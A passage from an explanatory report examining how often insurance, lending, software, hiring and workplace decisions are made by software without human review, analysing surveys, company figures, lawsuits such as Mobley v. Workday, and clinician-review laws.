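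The investigators called the data troubling regardless of whether software or people had made the decisions. They found no evidence showing how much Humana used automation to refuse requests. UnitedHealthcare responded that the report mischaracterized its practices and that federal criteria call for close scrutiny of post-acute care. CVS also said the report misrepresented it.

The CVS documents help explain why an insurer might automate approvals and keep people for refusals. The company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care, far more than it could save by automating approvals. When it tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals", the model approved too many requests that CVS thought it should refuse. An automatic approval saves a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a mistaken one can leave the insurer paying for a long stay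 in a facility. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to automate the requests that staff would almost certainly approve and have people examine the rest. CVS developed a similar program, which focused on requests with "a significant probability to be denied".

After the report, senators from both parties again demanded records from the three insurers, following new findings by the health department's inspector general, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

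### The lawsuits

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need, had replaced doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim depends on the insurer's promise that clinical staff would make the decisions, so a court would have to determine whether they did or merely approved the software's estimates. Patients filed a similar suit against Humana in December 2023.

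The suit against Cigna followed a news report that the company was rejecting claims without a doctor reading them. Its doctors signed the refusals, reportedly after about a second each. Cigna replied that the software only matches codes and isn't AI, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews happen after treatment. That may be accurate, but a patient can still be left with the bill. A survey would not record these refusals as automated if it counted only AI or accepted a doctor's signature as review.

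Cole and colleagues describe a case against State Farm, a home and motor insurer, in which Black homeowners allege that its algorithms led to racial disparities in how it processed claims. The case is about who gets reviewed. Human review can itself be a burden if software sends some customers to an investigator while paying others at once.

Appeals give some idea of how many denials are wrong. *Model act on insurer’s use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a presentation for the American Medical Association, cites KFF's finding that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage and won 81.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed 9.6% of all these denials. If the reversals were right, at least that share of denials was wrong. Other wrong denials may go unappealed, since only 20% of doctors in the association's own survey said they always appeal.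 These figures don't separate denials made with software from those made without it, so they can't show which kind is wrong more often.

### Laws that require a clinician

California passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) in 2024. It lets health insurers use AI, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or modify care because it isn't medically necessary. Carroll also lists clinician-review laws in Illinois (HB 2472) and Arizona (HB 2175, passed in 2025). Federal rules for Medicare Advantage have required a suitable health professional to review such denials since 2024. State laws mostly don't apply to those plans, or to the many large employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves.

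Congress could override the state laws. On December 4, 2025, the NAIC urged congressional leaders to reject any moratorium on state regulation of AI. It warned that earlier drafts of the moratorium had defined "automated decision system" so broadly that routine claims processing could be disrupted, according to CollisionWeek's *State Insurance Regulators Oppose Federal AI Moratorium, Cite Risk to Claims Operations* (2025). A moratorium with such a broad definition could plausibly also apply to state laws on who may refuse a claim.

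Clinician-review laws probably reinforce the split between approvals and refusals more than they created it. In 2021, motor insurers used AI to approve claims but not to refuse them, even though no clinician-review law applied to vehicle damage. Insurers can lose money on a mistaken approval and be sued over a mistaken refusal, so they have reasons to keep a person involved. Those reasons may be enough for most insurers to keep reviewers for medical refusals even if Congress suspended the state laws.

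The laws also don't cover many refusals, because they apply only to judgments about medical necessity. An insurer can also refuse a claim because it is a duplicate, the policy had lapsed or the treatment is excluded, and software can apply those rules by itself. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, pays 800, refuses 170 on such administrative grounds and refuses 30 as medically unnecessary. If a clinician decided only those 30, the insurer would comply with a law like California's and could still automate all its payments, 85% of its refusals and 97% of its claims overall.

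## Surveys and company counts of how much autonomy AI is given in finance and software

American insurance regulators asked insurers how many of their algorithms act alone, not how many claims those algorithms settle. UK financial regulators have taken a similar approach. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The figure for the highest level of autonomy was 2% in both the 2024 and 2026 surveys. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that autonomy stayed the same, and both are compatible with software making most decisions by itself.

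### The UK surveys up to 2024

The 2019 and 2022 surveys covered machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules someone wrote. In 2022, 58% of responding firms used it and another 14% planned to. In 2024, 75% used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These figures count a bank that uses AI only to summarize emails the same as one that lets it refuse loans.

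In the 2024 survey, 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, reported their AI use cases, which are particular jobs they give to AI, such as detecting fraud. Of these use cases, 55% had some degree of automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. The regulators classed systems as semi-autonomous if they make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to involve people when a decision is critical or ambiguous.

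That middle category is most safely read as 13% to 24% of all use cases, though the report's wording favors 13%. In three places, the report puts the category at 24% "of those", meaning 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. But the fully autonomous figure in the same breakdown is a share of all use cases, so the 24% may be too. The chart's title refers to use cases and its subtitle to firms, so it doesn't settle the question.

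A semi-autonomous system can make many fully automated decisions. Upstart, which makes about 91% of its loans with no human involvement, would probably count as semi-autonomous. Together, the two categories cover between 15% and 26% of use cases. That range is a better estimate than 2% for the share of use cases that allow at least some decisions without human review.

Firms may also not know how much their software decides. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied some of it.

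### How 2% of use cases can make most of the decisions

A count of use cases, like a count of systems, ignores how many decisions each one makes. Take an invented bank with 50 use cases, divided in roughly the proportions of the 2024 survey if the 24% is a share of all use cases:

| | Use cases | Decisions per month | Made without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter for card payments, fully autonomous | 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
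| Semi-autonomous systems that refer one case in ten to staff | 12 | 120,000 | 108,000 |
| Systems that advise staff, who decide every case | 37 | 370,000 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 2,490,000 | 2,108,000 |

Only 2% of the bank's use cases are fully autonomous, but 85% of its decisions are made without human review. The fraud filter alone accounts for 80%.

More generally, let $u$ be the share of use cases that are fully autonomous, and let $k$ be how many times more decisions the average one makes than the average of the rest. If people review everything in the other use cases, the automated share of decisions is

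$$a = \frac{uk}{uk + (1 - u)}$$

When $u$ is 2%, this exceeds one half if $k$ is above 49. The fraud filter in the example makes 200 times as many decisions as each of the other systems, which is a realistic ratio for card payments. A third of the firms in the 2024 survey used AI to detect fraud, but the survey doesn't show how many of them let it block payments on its own.

The 85% is also a poor answer because it combines card payments with loans, and the payments are so numerous that they determine the result. A loan applicant would want to know the share for loans alone, which is zero if staff at this bank decide every loan. The regulators would need to ask for the number of decisions of each kind and how many of them a person examined first.

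### The 2026 survey

The regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26. Participation was voluntary, though the law firm Burges Salmon wrote while the survey was open that all firms were encouraged to take part. Firms that use a lot of AI may have been more willing to respond.

There were 196 responses, but only 105 firms completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often by operating other software. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. A firm could report several levels of autonomy:

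| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% therefore represents two firms, and one more firm would have raised it to 3%. A percentage based on so few firms can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

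The two middle rows are more informative. Nearly half the firms had agents that could act within predefined rules, and any such action is a fully automated decision if nobody approves it first. Many of these actions probably didn't affect customers, since the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

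Large investment firms seem equally cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

The questions about agents leave out most of the automation that lenders and insurers already had, such as credit models that refuse applicants below a cutoff. The NAIC's health survey similarly excluded software that follows fixed rules.

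### Why the two 2% figures are not a trend

The 2% in 2024 is a share of use cases for all kinds of AI, while the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms and includes only agents. Even if the technology were the same, a share of use cases couldn't be converted into a share of firms. Suppose 100 firms have ten use cases each, and 20 of the 1,000 use cases (2%) are fully autonomous. The share of firms with a fully autonomous system is 2% if two firms own all 20, but 20% if 20 firms own one each.

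DIGIT and Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, compare several 2026 results with those from 2024, but neither updates the figure of 55% of use cases with automated decision-making. The adoption figure for 2026 is 86% of firms, but the regulators caution against comparing it directly with earlier years because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

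A repeat of the 2024 question could still mislead, because the mix of systems has changed. Firms rate the materiality of their own AI systems, meaning each system's impact, which can reflect how many customers it affects. Wraight reports that firms rated 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have grown at least 2.3-fold (16 divided by 7). Some of that growth comes from the larger number of respondents, but firms have also added many low-impact systems.

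Such growth can lower the share of autonomous systems even if human review doesn't increase. If the invented bank gave its staff 50 new writing assistants, its fully autonomous use cases would fall from 2% to 1% of the total, but its fraud filter would still screen two million payments a month.

The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer. The national percentages could therefore change if one large bank listed its chatbots separately instead of as one system.

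The survey also offers some evidence on review after the fact. Of the firms that completed the full version, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

### The Cambridge survey

A larger international survey has the same limits. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 628 organizations surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 352 were financial companies and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial companies, 52% were adopting agents, including 29% that were only running pilots and 23% that had gone further.

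The UK figure of 80% is much higher, but the surveys are too different for the gap to show how quickly agents spread within a year. More than half the organizations in the Cambridge sample were in emerging and developing economies, and 37% of its financial companies had 50 employees or fewer. The British regulators asked whether firms had deployed agents, while the Cambridge researchers asked how far adoption had progressed. Both samples were self-selected.

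The Cambridge researchers also found that 55% of the financial companies, 51% of the vendors and 42% of the regulators worried about loss of human oversight. The companies may be more worried than their regulators because they can see review weakening from the inside, but a company can also name a risk because it has read about it or is working hard to prevent it. The 55% therefore doesn't show how many companies have people who stopped checking decisions.

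The report makes a stronger claim about software engineering, arguing that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how much of the code people read. It found that 42% of the financial companies had fully automated software engineering or supported it with AI in deployed systems.

### Code changes as decisions

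When a company accepts a change to its software, it makes a decision that can affect many others. An edit to the code that sets a lender's cutoff, for example, changes the outcome for every later applicant near the line. The usual process has four steps:

1. A programmer or an AI system writes the change.
2. Automatic tests check whether the software still works.
3. Another programmer reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it.
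4. The company merges the change, which makes it part of the shared code.

A merge decision is fully automated if nobody examines the change first. This was possible long before AI could write much code. Small teams often skip review, and many companies let simple programs merge routine updates to the components they use, so any trend starts above zero.

Most of the figures that companies publish measure how much code AI writes, not how much is merged without human review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in 2026. Google says that human developers then review this code. If they review all of it, none was merged without human review, even as the share written by AI tripled.

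Anthropic reported that AI had generated more than 80% of the code it merged by May 2026 and that its engineers' output per quarter had grown eightfold, according to *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The growth in output matters more for review than the 80% share does. If people spent the same total time reading code, each line would get an eighth of the attention it used to, and review could become a formality even if a person still approved every change. Anthropic could avoid this by having engineers use the time AI saves them on writing code to review it instead.

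A figure from Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring human involvement. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute and about 12% did not, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

That 12% counts changes made without human steering or contribution, whereas the automation share depends on whether a person reviewed the change. An engineer who tells an AI system what to build has steered the change, even if nobody reads the result. An AI system might also find and fix a fault with no guidance, then wait for an engineer to approve the fix. Out of 1,000 changes, 120 would have involved no steering or contribution. If people reviewed only those 120 before the merge, because they seemed riskier, the automation share would be 88%. If people reviewed all 1,000, it would be zero. Google's statement that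 developers review AI-written code suggests that the true figure is near the bottom of this range, at least if DeepMind follows the same practice.

The 88% is also a single measurement, so it doesn't show how fast human involvement is falling. It would be much more useful if DeepMind repeated the measurement every few months with the same definition and separately reported how many changes a person had read.

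Outsiders have little chance of producing such a series themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the question by itself.

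A count of unreviewed merges would probably reveal less about a company's research than the material Anthropic withheld, and it would be easy to produce because the systems that store code normally record who approved each change and when. A company could publish the percentage of changes merged without approval from a human account, along with the typical time between a request for review and the approval. The time would help reveal approvals that the percentage counts as human review but that came too fast for anyone to have read the code, such as 2,000 lines approved in ten seconds.

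## Recruiter surveys, audits and court records on automatic rejection of job applicants

Job seekers often hear that software rejects 75% of applications before a person reads them, while recruiters tend to say that their software rejects almost nobody. The best-known figures for both claims come from companies that sell help with résumés, and neither figure is based on a count of applications. The figures also conflict less than they seem to, because "rejected by software" can mean several things.

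### What the software does with an application

Most large employers use an applicant tracking system, which stores each application and records its status until the employer hires or rejects the applicant. The first screen is usually a set of knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds a nursing license. The employer chooses the questions and can have the system reject anyone who gives a disqualifying answer.

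The system also extracts job titles, dates, qualifications and skills from the résumé. A recruiter can filter on these, for example to see only applicants with a degree. The filter hides everyone else, although the system may not have formally rejected them.

Many systems also score or rank applicants. Candidate Skills Match, a tool from the software company Workday, compares the skills in a job posting with those in the application and grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday's Spotlight tool also considers location, experience and education, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. Recruiters can use a score to decide whose application to read first, or the employer can reject everyone below a cutoff. Enhancv, which sells résumé tools, gives two examples of cutoffs, a 75% match between the résumé and the job, and seven of ten required skills.

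Some employers add an automated interview, in which applicants answer questions from an AI voice or a recording. Software or a recruiter may then grade the answers.

Finally, the system sends the rejection messages, often to everyone still waiting when the employer fills the job. An automated message doesn't prove that the decision was automated, because a recruiter may have read the application days earlier.

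### Which rejections have no human review

Rejections by knockout question or score cutoff are fully automated decisions, because they take effect before anyone examines the application. Recruiters often leave out knockout questions when they talk about software rejecting people, reasoning that the employer wrote the rule and the applicant was ineligible. But an applicant who misreads the question is rejected too, and no one checks the application to catch the mistake.

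Applications that nobody opens are harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter reads the 60 highest-ranked applications, fills the job from those, and presses a button that rejects the other 160. Those 160 rejections are also decisions without human review, because the recruiter examined none of the applications, even though the software only ranked them and a person pressed the button. *Yes, Virginia, ATS do reject candidates based on the keywords* (2024), a careers article from the University of Kentucky, similarly argues that applicants could fairly complain of rejection by software once applicant tracking systems began to rank them.

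An application can also go unread because it came late. ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026) reports that recruiters often pause or withdraw a posting once they have a strong early batch. More than half of the recruiters interviewed said that applying within the first two or three days greatly improves the chance of being seen. Someone who applies on day ten may get no human review even though no software has evaluated their application. Good data would list these cases separately, because a ban on AI scoring wouldn't help late applicants.

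An invented vacancy with 250 applications shows how much the definition matters:

| What happened | Applications | Did a person examine the application? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a knockout question | 30 | No |
| Ranked too low or arrived too late for anyone to open | 160 | No |
| Opened and rejected | 59 | Yes |
| Hired | 1 | Yes |

Of the 249 rejections, software made 12% by rule, and 76% had no human review. The software's ranking helped determine which applications nobody opened, although the software didn't itself reject anyone for the content of a résumé.

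### The origin of the 75% figure

Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) suggested that the 75% rejection rate probably came from Preptel, a company that sold job-search services. *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth*, a post on the careers blog The Interview Guys, traces it to a 2012 Preptel sales pitch and adds that the company later went out of business. Preptel had a clear interest in a high number because it sold its services to applicants who feared rejection.

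The claim also changed as it spread. Fortune's reader had asked about a rejection rate, but by 2019, according to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren't Excluding Job Applicants*, CNBC had run a headline claiming that no human ever reads 75% of résumés, on an article that credited Preptel. In the invented vacancy above, the rejection rate would be 12% and the share of résumés never read by a human would be 76%. HiringThing sells applicant tracking software, so it has a reason to blame people rather than systems, but its account of the figure's origin agrees with the others.

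The 75% figure has no known sample or method, so it can't be used as an estimate or as the starting point for a trend. The actual share of applications that nobody reads could still be close to 75%, or well above it at employers that attract thousands of applicants.

### What "Hidden Workers" found

The most substantial survey is *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. It surveyed 2,275 executives in the US, the UK and Germany in January and February 2020. Of the employers, 63% used a recruitment management system, which works alongside an applicant tracking system to score candidates and automate other steps. Among those users, 94% had it filter or rank applicants for middle-skills jobs, and 92% for high-skills jobs.

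The 94% covers employers that "filter or rank" applicants, so it would include both an employer that only sorts its list and then reads every application and one that automatically rejects nine applicants in ten.

The researchers also asked, for each of a list of criteria, whether the system used it to rank candidates or to filter them out. For middle-skills jobs, 48% of those asked said that it filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. Fuller and colleagues describe this as almost half the companies surveyed, but they put the question only to employers whose systems filter or rank. As a share of all the employers surveyed, it is about 0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48, or 28%.

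Many employers use this single, rather crude rule. The researchers write that recruiters never see the applications it removes, including those of people who stopped work because of a difficult pregnancy or a sick spouse. In WorkingNation's *AI-powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent, creating hidden workers*, Fuller said that people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified can drop out "having never been assessed by a human being".

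In the same study, 78% of business leaders estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of middle-skills candidates. This is decent evidence that filtering removes many applicants, but it doesn't support a precise share such as 75%. The estimates come from executives, many of whom probably don't handle applications themselves, and they don't show whether a recruiter looked at any of the people eliminated.

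The study also reports that 94% of employers said their process screened out qualified middle-skills candidates. That figure includes every employer that answered "sometimes", which could describe one that loses a single qualified applicant a year.

News coverage overstated the study's findings. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021) reported that automated systems were filtering 27 million "hidden workers" out of job applications in the US. Fuller and colleagues estimated the 27 million from population survey data and economic modeling, not from software records. The total includes part-time workers who want or could take more hours. A third of the total, about nine million people, weren't looking for work, so they had no applications for software to reject.

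### The survey of 25 recruiters

People who dispute the 75% claim now usually cite Enhancv's finding that 92% of recruiters say their system doesn't automatically reject résumés for formatting, design or content. Enhancv interviewed 25 recruiters in the US, so the 92% is 23 people.

Williams (2025) reported in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* that the 25 recruiters work in fields from health care to publishing and use more than ten systems. That variety doesn't make up for the small sample. Even if Enhancv had drawn the recruiters at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share whose systems reject on content would run from about 1% to 26%. The two recruiters whose systems do so could also handle more applications than the other 23 combined.

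| | *Hidden Workers* | Enhancv |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews or survey | January–February 2020 | September–October 2025 |
| Who answered | 2,275 executives in three countries | 25 recruiters in the US |
| What they were asked | Whether the system ranks or filters out candidates on each criterion | Whether the system automatically rejects on formatting, design or content |
| Result | 48% of those with such a system filter middle-skills applicants on long employment gaps | 8% reject on content |
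| Who paid | Harvard Business School, with staff time from Accenture | Enhancv, which sells résumé tools |

The two results don't show that automatic rejection fell between 2020 and 2025. A filter that hides applicants from the recruiter's list counts in the first survey but may not count as a rejection in the second. Executives may also know less than recruiters about how the software works, and recruiters may be reluctant to say they leave decisions to it.

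Enhancv itself reports that knockout rules for eligibility are common, and that most teams use scores and filters to choose whom to review first. Both practices can produce decisions without human review, so the interviews are consistent with the hypothetical vacancy. Enhancv's press release *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026) omits this qualification and states that the systems "do not auto-reject resumes". It gives the same sample size and the same 92% as in 2025, so it appears to report the same interviews again rather than a second survey.

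HR Gazette changed the meaning of the figure by writing that 92% of rejections are "manual or eligibility-driven". The 92% was a share of recruiters, and the quoted phrase also groups human decisions with knockout rules, which are the clearest case of automation. Other coverage had a commercial link. For example, Rolling Stone UK published Stojan's article *Your resume is not being rejected by bots* in partnership with Enhancv.

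### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday could eventually produce much better data. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and every employer turned him down. He alleges that the company's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025, the judge let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could opt in to a collective action on the age claim.

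The largest number in this debate comes from Workday, which argued in the case that the group would be unmanageably big because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the figure but calls it a rough estimate that ignores the limits on who may join the group.

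The 1.1 billion figure covers all rejections, including those by recruiters who read the whole application. Fully automated rejections would number 55 million if software alone made 5% of the total, and more than a billion if it made 95%. The figure also counts applications rather than applicants, so Mobley would be counted over 100 times.

Even a full list of the people who qualify for the collective wouldn't show what share of applicants were rejected without human review. To qualify, an applicant must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI without being recommended for hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. Someone with a "low" score could therefore qualify even if a recruiter then read the application carefully. Someone whom software rejected under a rule that the employer alone had chosen would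 not qualify, because the court compared such a rule to a spreadsheet that the employer operates itself.

Workday and Mobley also disagree about whether the AI can reject anyone by itself. Workday says it can't without some participation by the employer. The complaint quotes Workday's website, where the company offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Both descriptions could be accurate, since an employer could participate by switching on a setting once and then not review the thousands of applications that follow. The court didn't settle the point because Mobley's theory only requires that the AI took part in the decision.

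In June 2026, the court allowed most of an expanded complaint to proceed, including claims under California law from people who live outside the state, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The court dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

Workday made two filings in the case on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, it opposes letting applicants sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asks the judge to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI assessed their applications. A hearing on both filings is due on March 9, 2027.

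According to the filings, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 had not, so about 18% had. Workday points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. This is a fair argument against blaming its AI for every rejection, but it doesn't show that people read the applications at employers that hadn't enabled the features. Those employers could still have used knockout rules or left most applications unopened. The 18% is a share of the employers these plaintiffs applied to, not of applications.

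### Bias audits in New York City and the UK

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so it probably doesn't cover a plain knockout question.

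A typical audit gives each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advanced) and impact ratio (that rate divided by the highest group's rate). If 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women advance, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. For tools that produce scores, the audit can instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

These numbers help detect discrimination, but they don't show who made the decisions. The ratio in the example is 0.75 whether software rejected the other 1,300 applicants by itself or recruiters read all of their applications.

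Few employers publish even that much. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% had posted an audit, but this doesn't show how many use such tools or how many obey the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer that concludes its recruiters keep enough discretion posts nothing, and its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law or has no such software.

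The city hasn't resolved this uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

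New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on automated employment decision tools, which may provide more data. The law's title refers to the effects on employees, though, so the report may include little about rejected applicants.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics, and some guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. Recruiters never see the candidates such filters remove. The regulator was examining how suppliers handled personal data, so it didn't count how many applicants the filters excluded or how many rejections recruiters had reviewed.

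### Experiments with AI interviewers and screeners

A company can automate job interviews and still have people decide whom to hire. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardized test, to decide whom to hire.

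Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. The firm could automate all its interviews and still have no automated hiring decisions, as long as people made those decisions.

Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) reports a warning from research on AI interviewers that giving recruiters AI scores overrides human hiring decisions. If so, human review would be partly nominal, although the measured share of automated decisions would stay at zero.

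In an earlier experiment, software did decide that some applicants would get an interview. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* studied applicants for software engineering jobs at a technology company. Of those whom a model rated highly, the company interviewed a random group without human screening and left the rest to its screeners. Candidates whom the model picked against the screeners' judgment were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer. The interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been selected.

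The company had automated only the decision to give someone a chance, and people still made the final choice. Health insurers say they use AI in a similar way, with software approving requests and people handling refusals. Most employers have more reason to automate rejections, since they have far more people to reject than to interview. A mistaken interview also takes up a few hours of staff time, whereas an employer can't easily see what it loses by rejecting someone by mistake.

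### Why there is no trend to measure

No public series shows how the share of unreviewed rejections has changed, because no law requires employers to report rejections by method. Large US employers file annual counts of their workers by race, sex and job category, but these don't cover rejected applicants. Software suppliers could provide much of the missing data by publishing the share of rejected applications that no recruiter opened, and a single supplier could cover thousands of employers. Workday told the court that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score an applicant received.

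The number of applications per vacancy is the best partial indicator of how the share of applicants reviewed by a human has changed. Fuller and colleagues cite an average of almost 120 applications per posting in the early 2010s and about 250 for corporate jobs by the end of the decade, with four to six people typically interviewed. A recruiter with time to read 100 applications per vacancy would read 83% of 120 but only 40% of 250. The share reviewed by a human could therefore have halved without any employer buying new software or changing a rule.

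The number of applications has probably grown since. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting an average of 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier, partly because AI tools had made applying easier. This growth makes a decline in human review likely but doesn't show how large the decline was, because the figures aren't adjusted for the number of vacancies and employers may have hired more recruiters or given them better tools.

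The timing of a rejection can suggest whether a person reviewed the application. A 2024 ruling in Mobley's case noted that he had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. A recruiter is unlikely to have read his application in that time. But a slow rejection doesn't show that someone read the application, because employers can set the software to wait several days before sending it. Getting no reply doesn't show that a person was never involved, either. In a Glassdoor study that Fortune cites, about 27% of applicants never heard back after a final-round interview, by which point someone at the company had usually met them.

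## Surveys of algorithmic management in workplaces and on gig platforms

After a company hires someone, software may also decide when that person works, which tasks they get and how their work is rated. Using software to do some or all of a manager's work is called algorithmic management. In surveys from 2024, estimates of the share of EU companies using it ranged from 14.5% to 79%. None of those surveys counted decisions, and most didn't separate software that decides from software that helps a manager decide. On gig platforms, where people get jobs one at a time through an app, software makes most of the routine decisions. The main dispute there is whether a person really makes the decision to close a worker's account.

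### The OECD's survey of managers

The highest figures come from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) uses a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers, each from a different firm, in six countries. The firms had at least 20 employees, and the interviews took place between June and August 2024. A firm counted as a user if it had at least one of 15 tools:

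- Four instruction tools, which allocate schedules, allocate tasks, assign clients to workers or explain how to do a task.
- Seven monitoring tools, which track completed work, working time, speed, location, fatigue, health and safety, or the content and tone of conversations.
- Four evaluation tools, which set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or rank workers on a leaderboard.

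| Share of firms with | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These percentages don't measure how many firms let software decide alone. The OECD counts tools that "fully or partially automate" a manager's task, as well as tools that collect data about workers without processing it. A firm that only records working hours electronically is in the same 79% as one whose software creates and sends out every roster without human review.

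Managers' answers suggest that many of the tools support decisions rather than make them. Of the managers who use them, 60% said the tools improved the quality of their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. Managers would be unlikely to report more autonomy if software had taken over their decisions. But the survey could only reach people who still worked as managers, so it would miss firms that had replaced their managers.

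The tool closest to automated discipline is software that sanctions poor performance. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had it, compared with 23% that had software to reward good performance. The 14% figure doesn't show whether the software imposed sanctions or recommended them to a manager.

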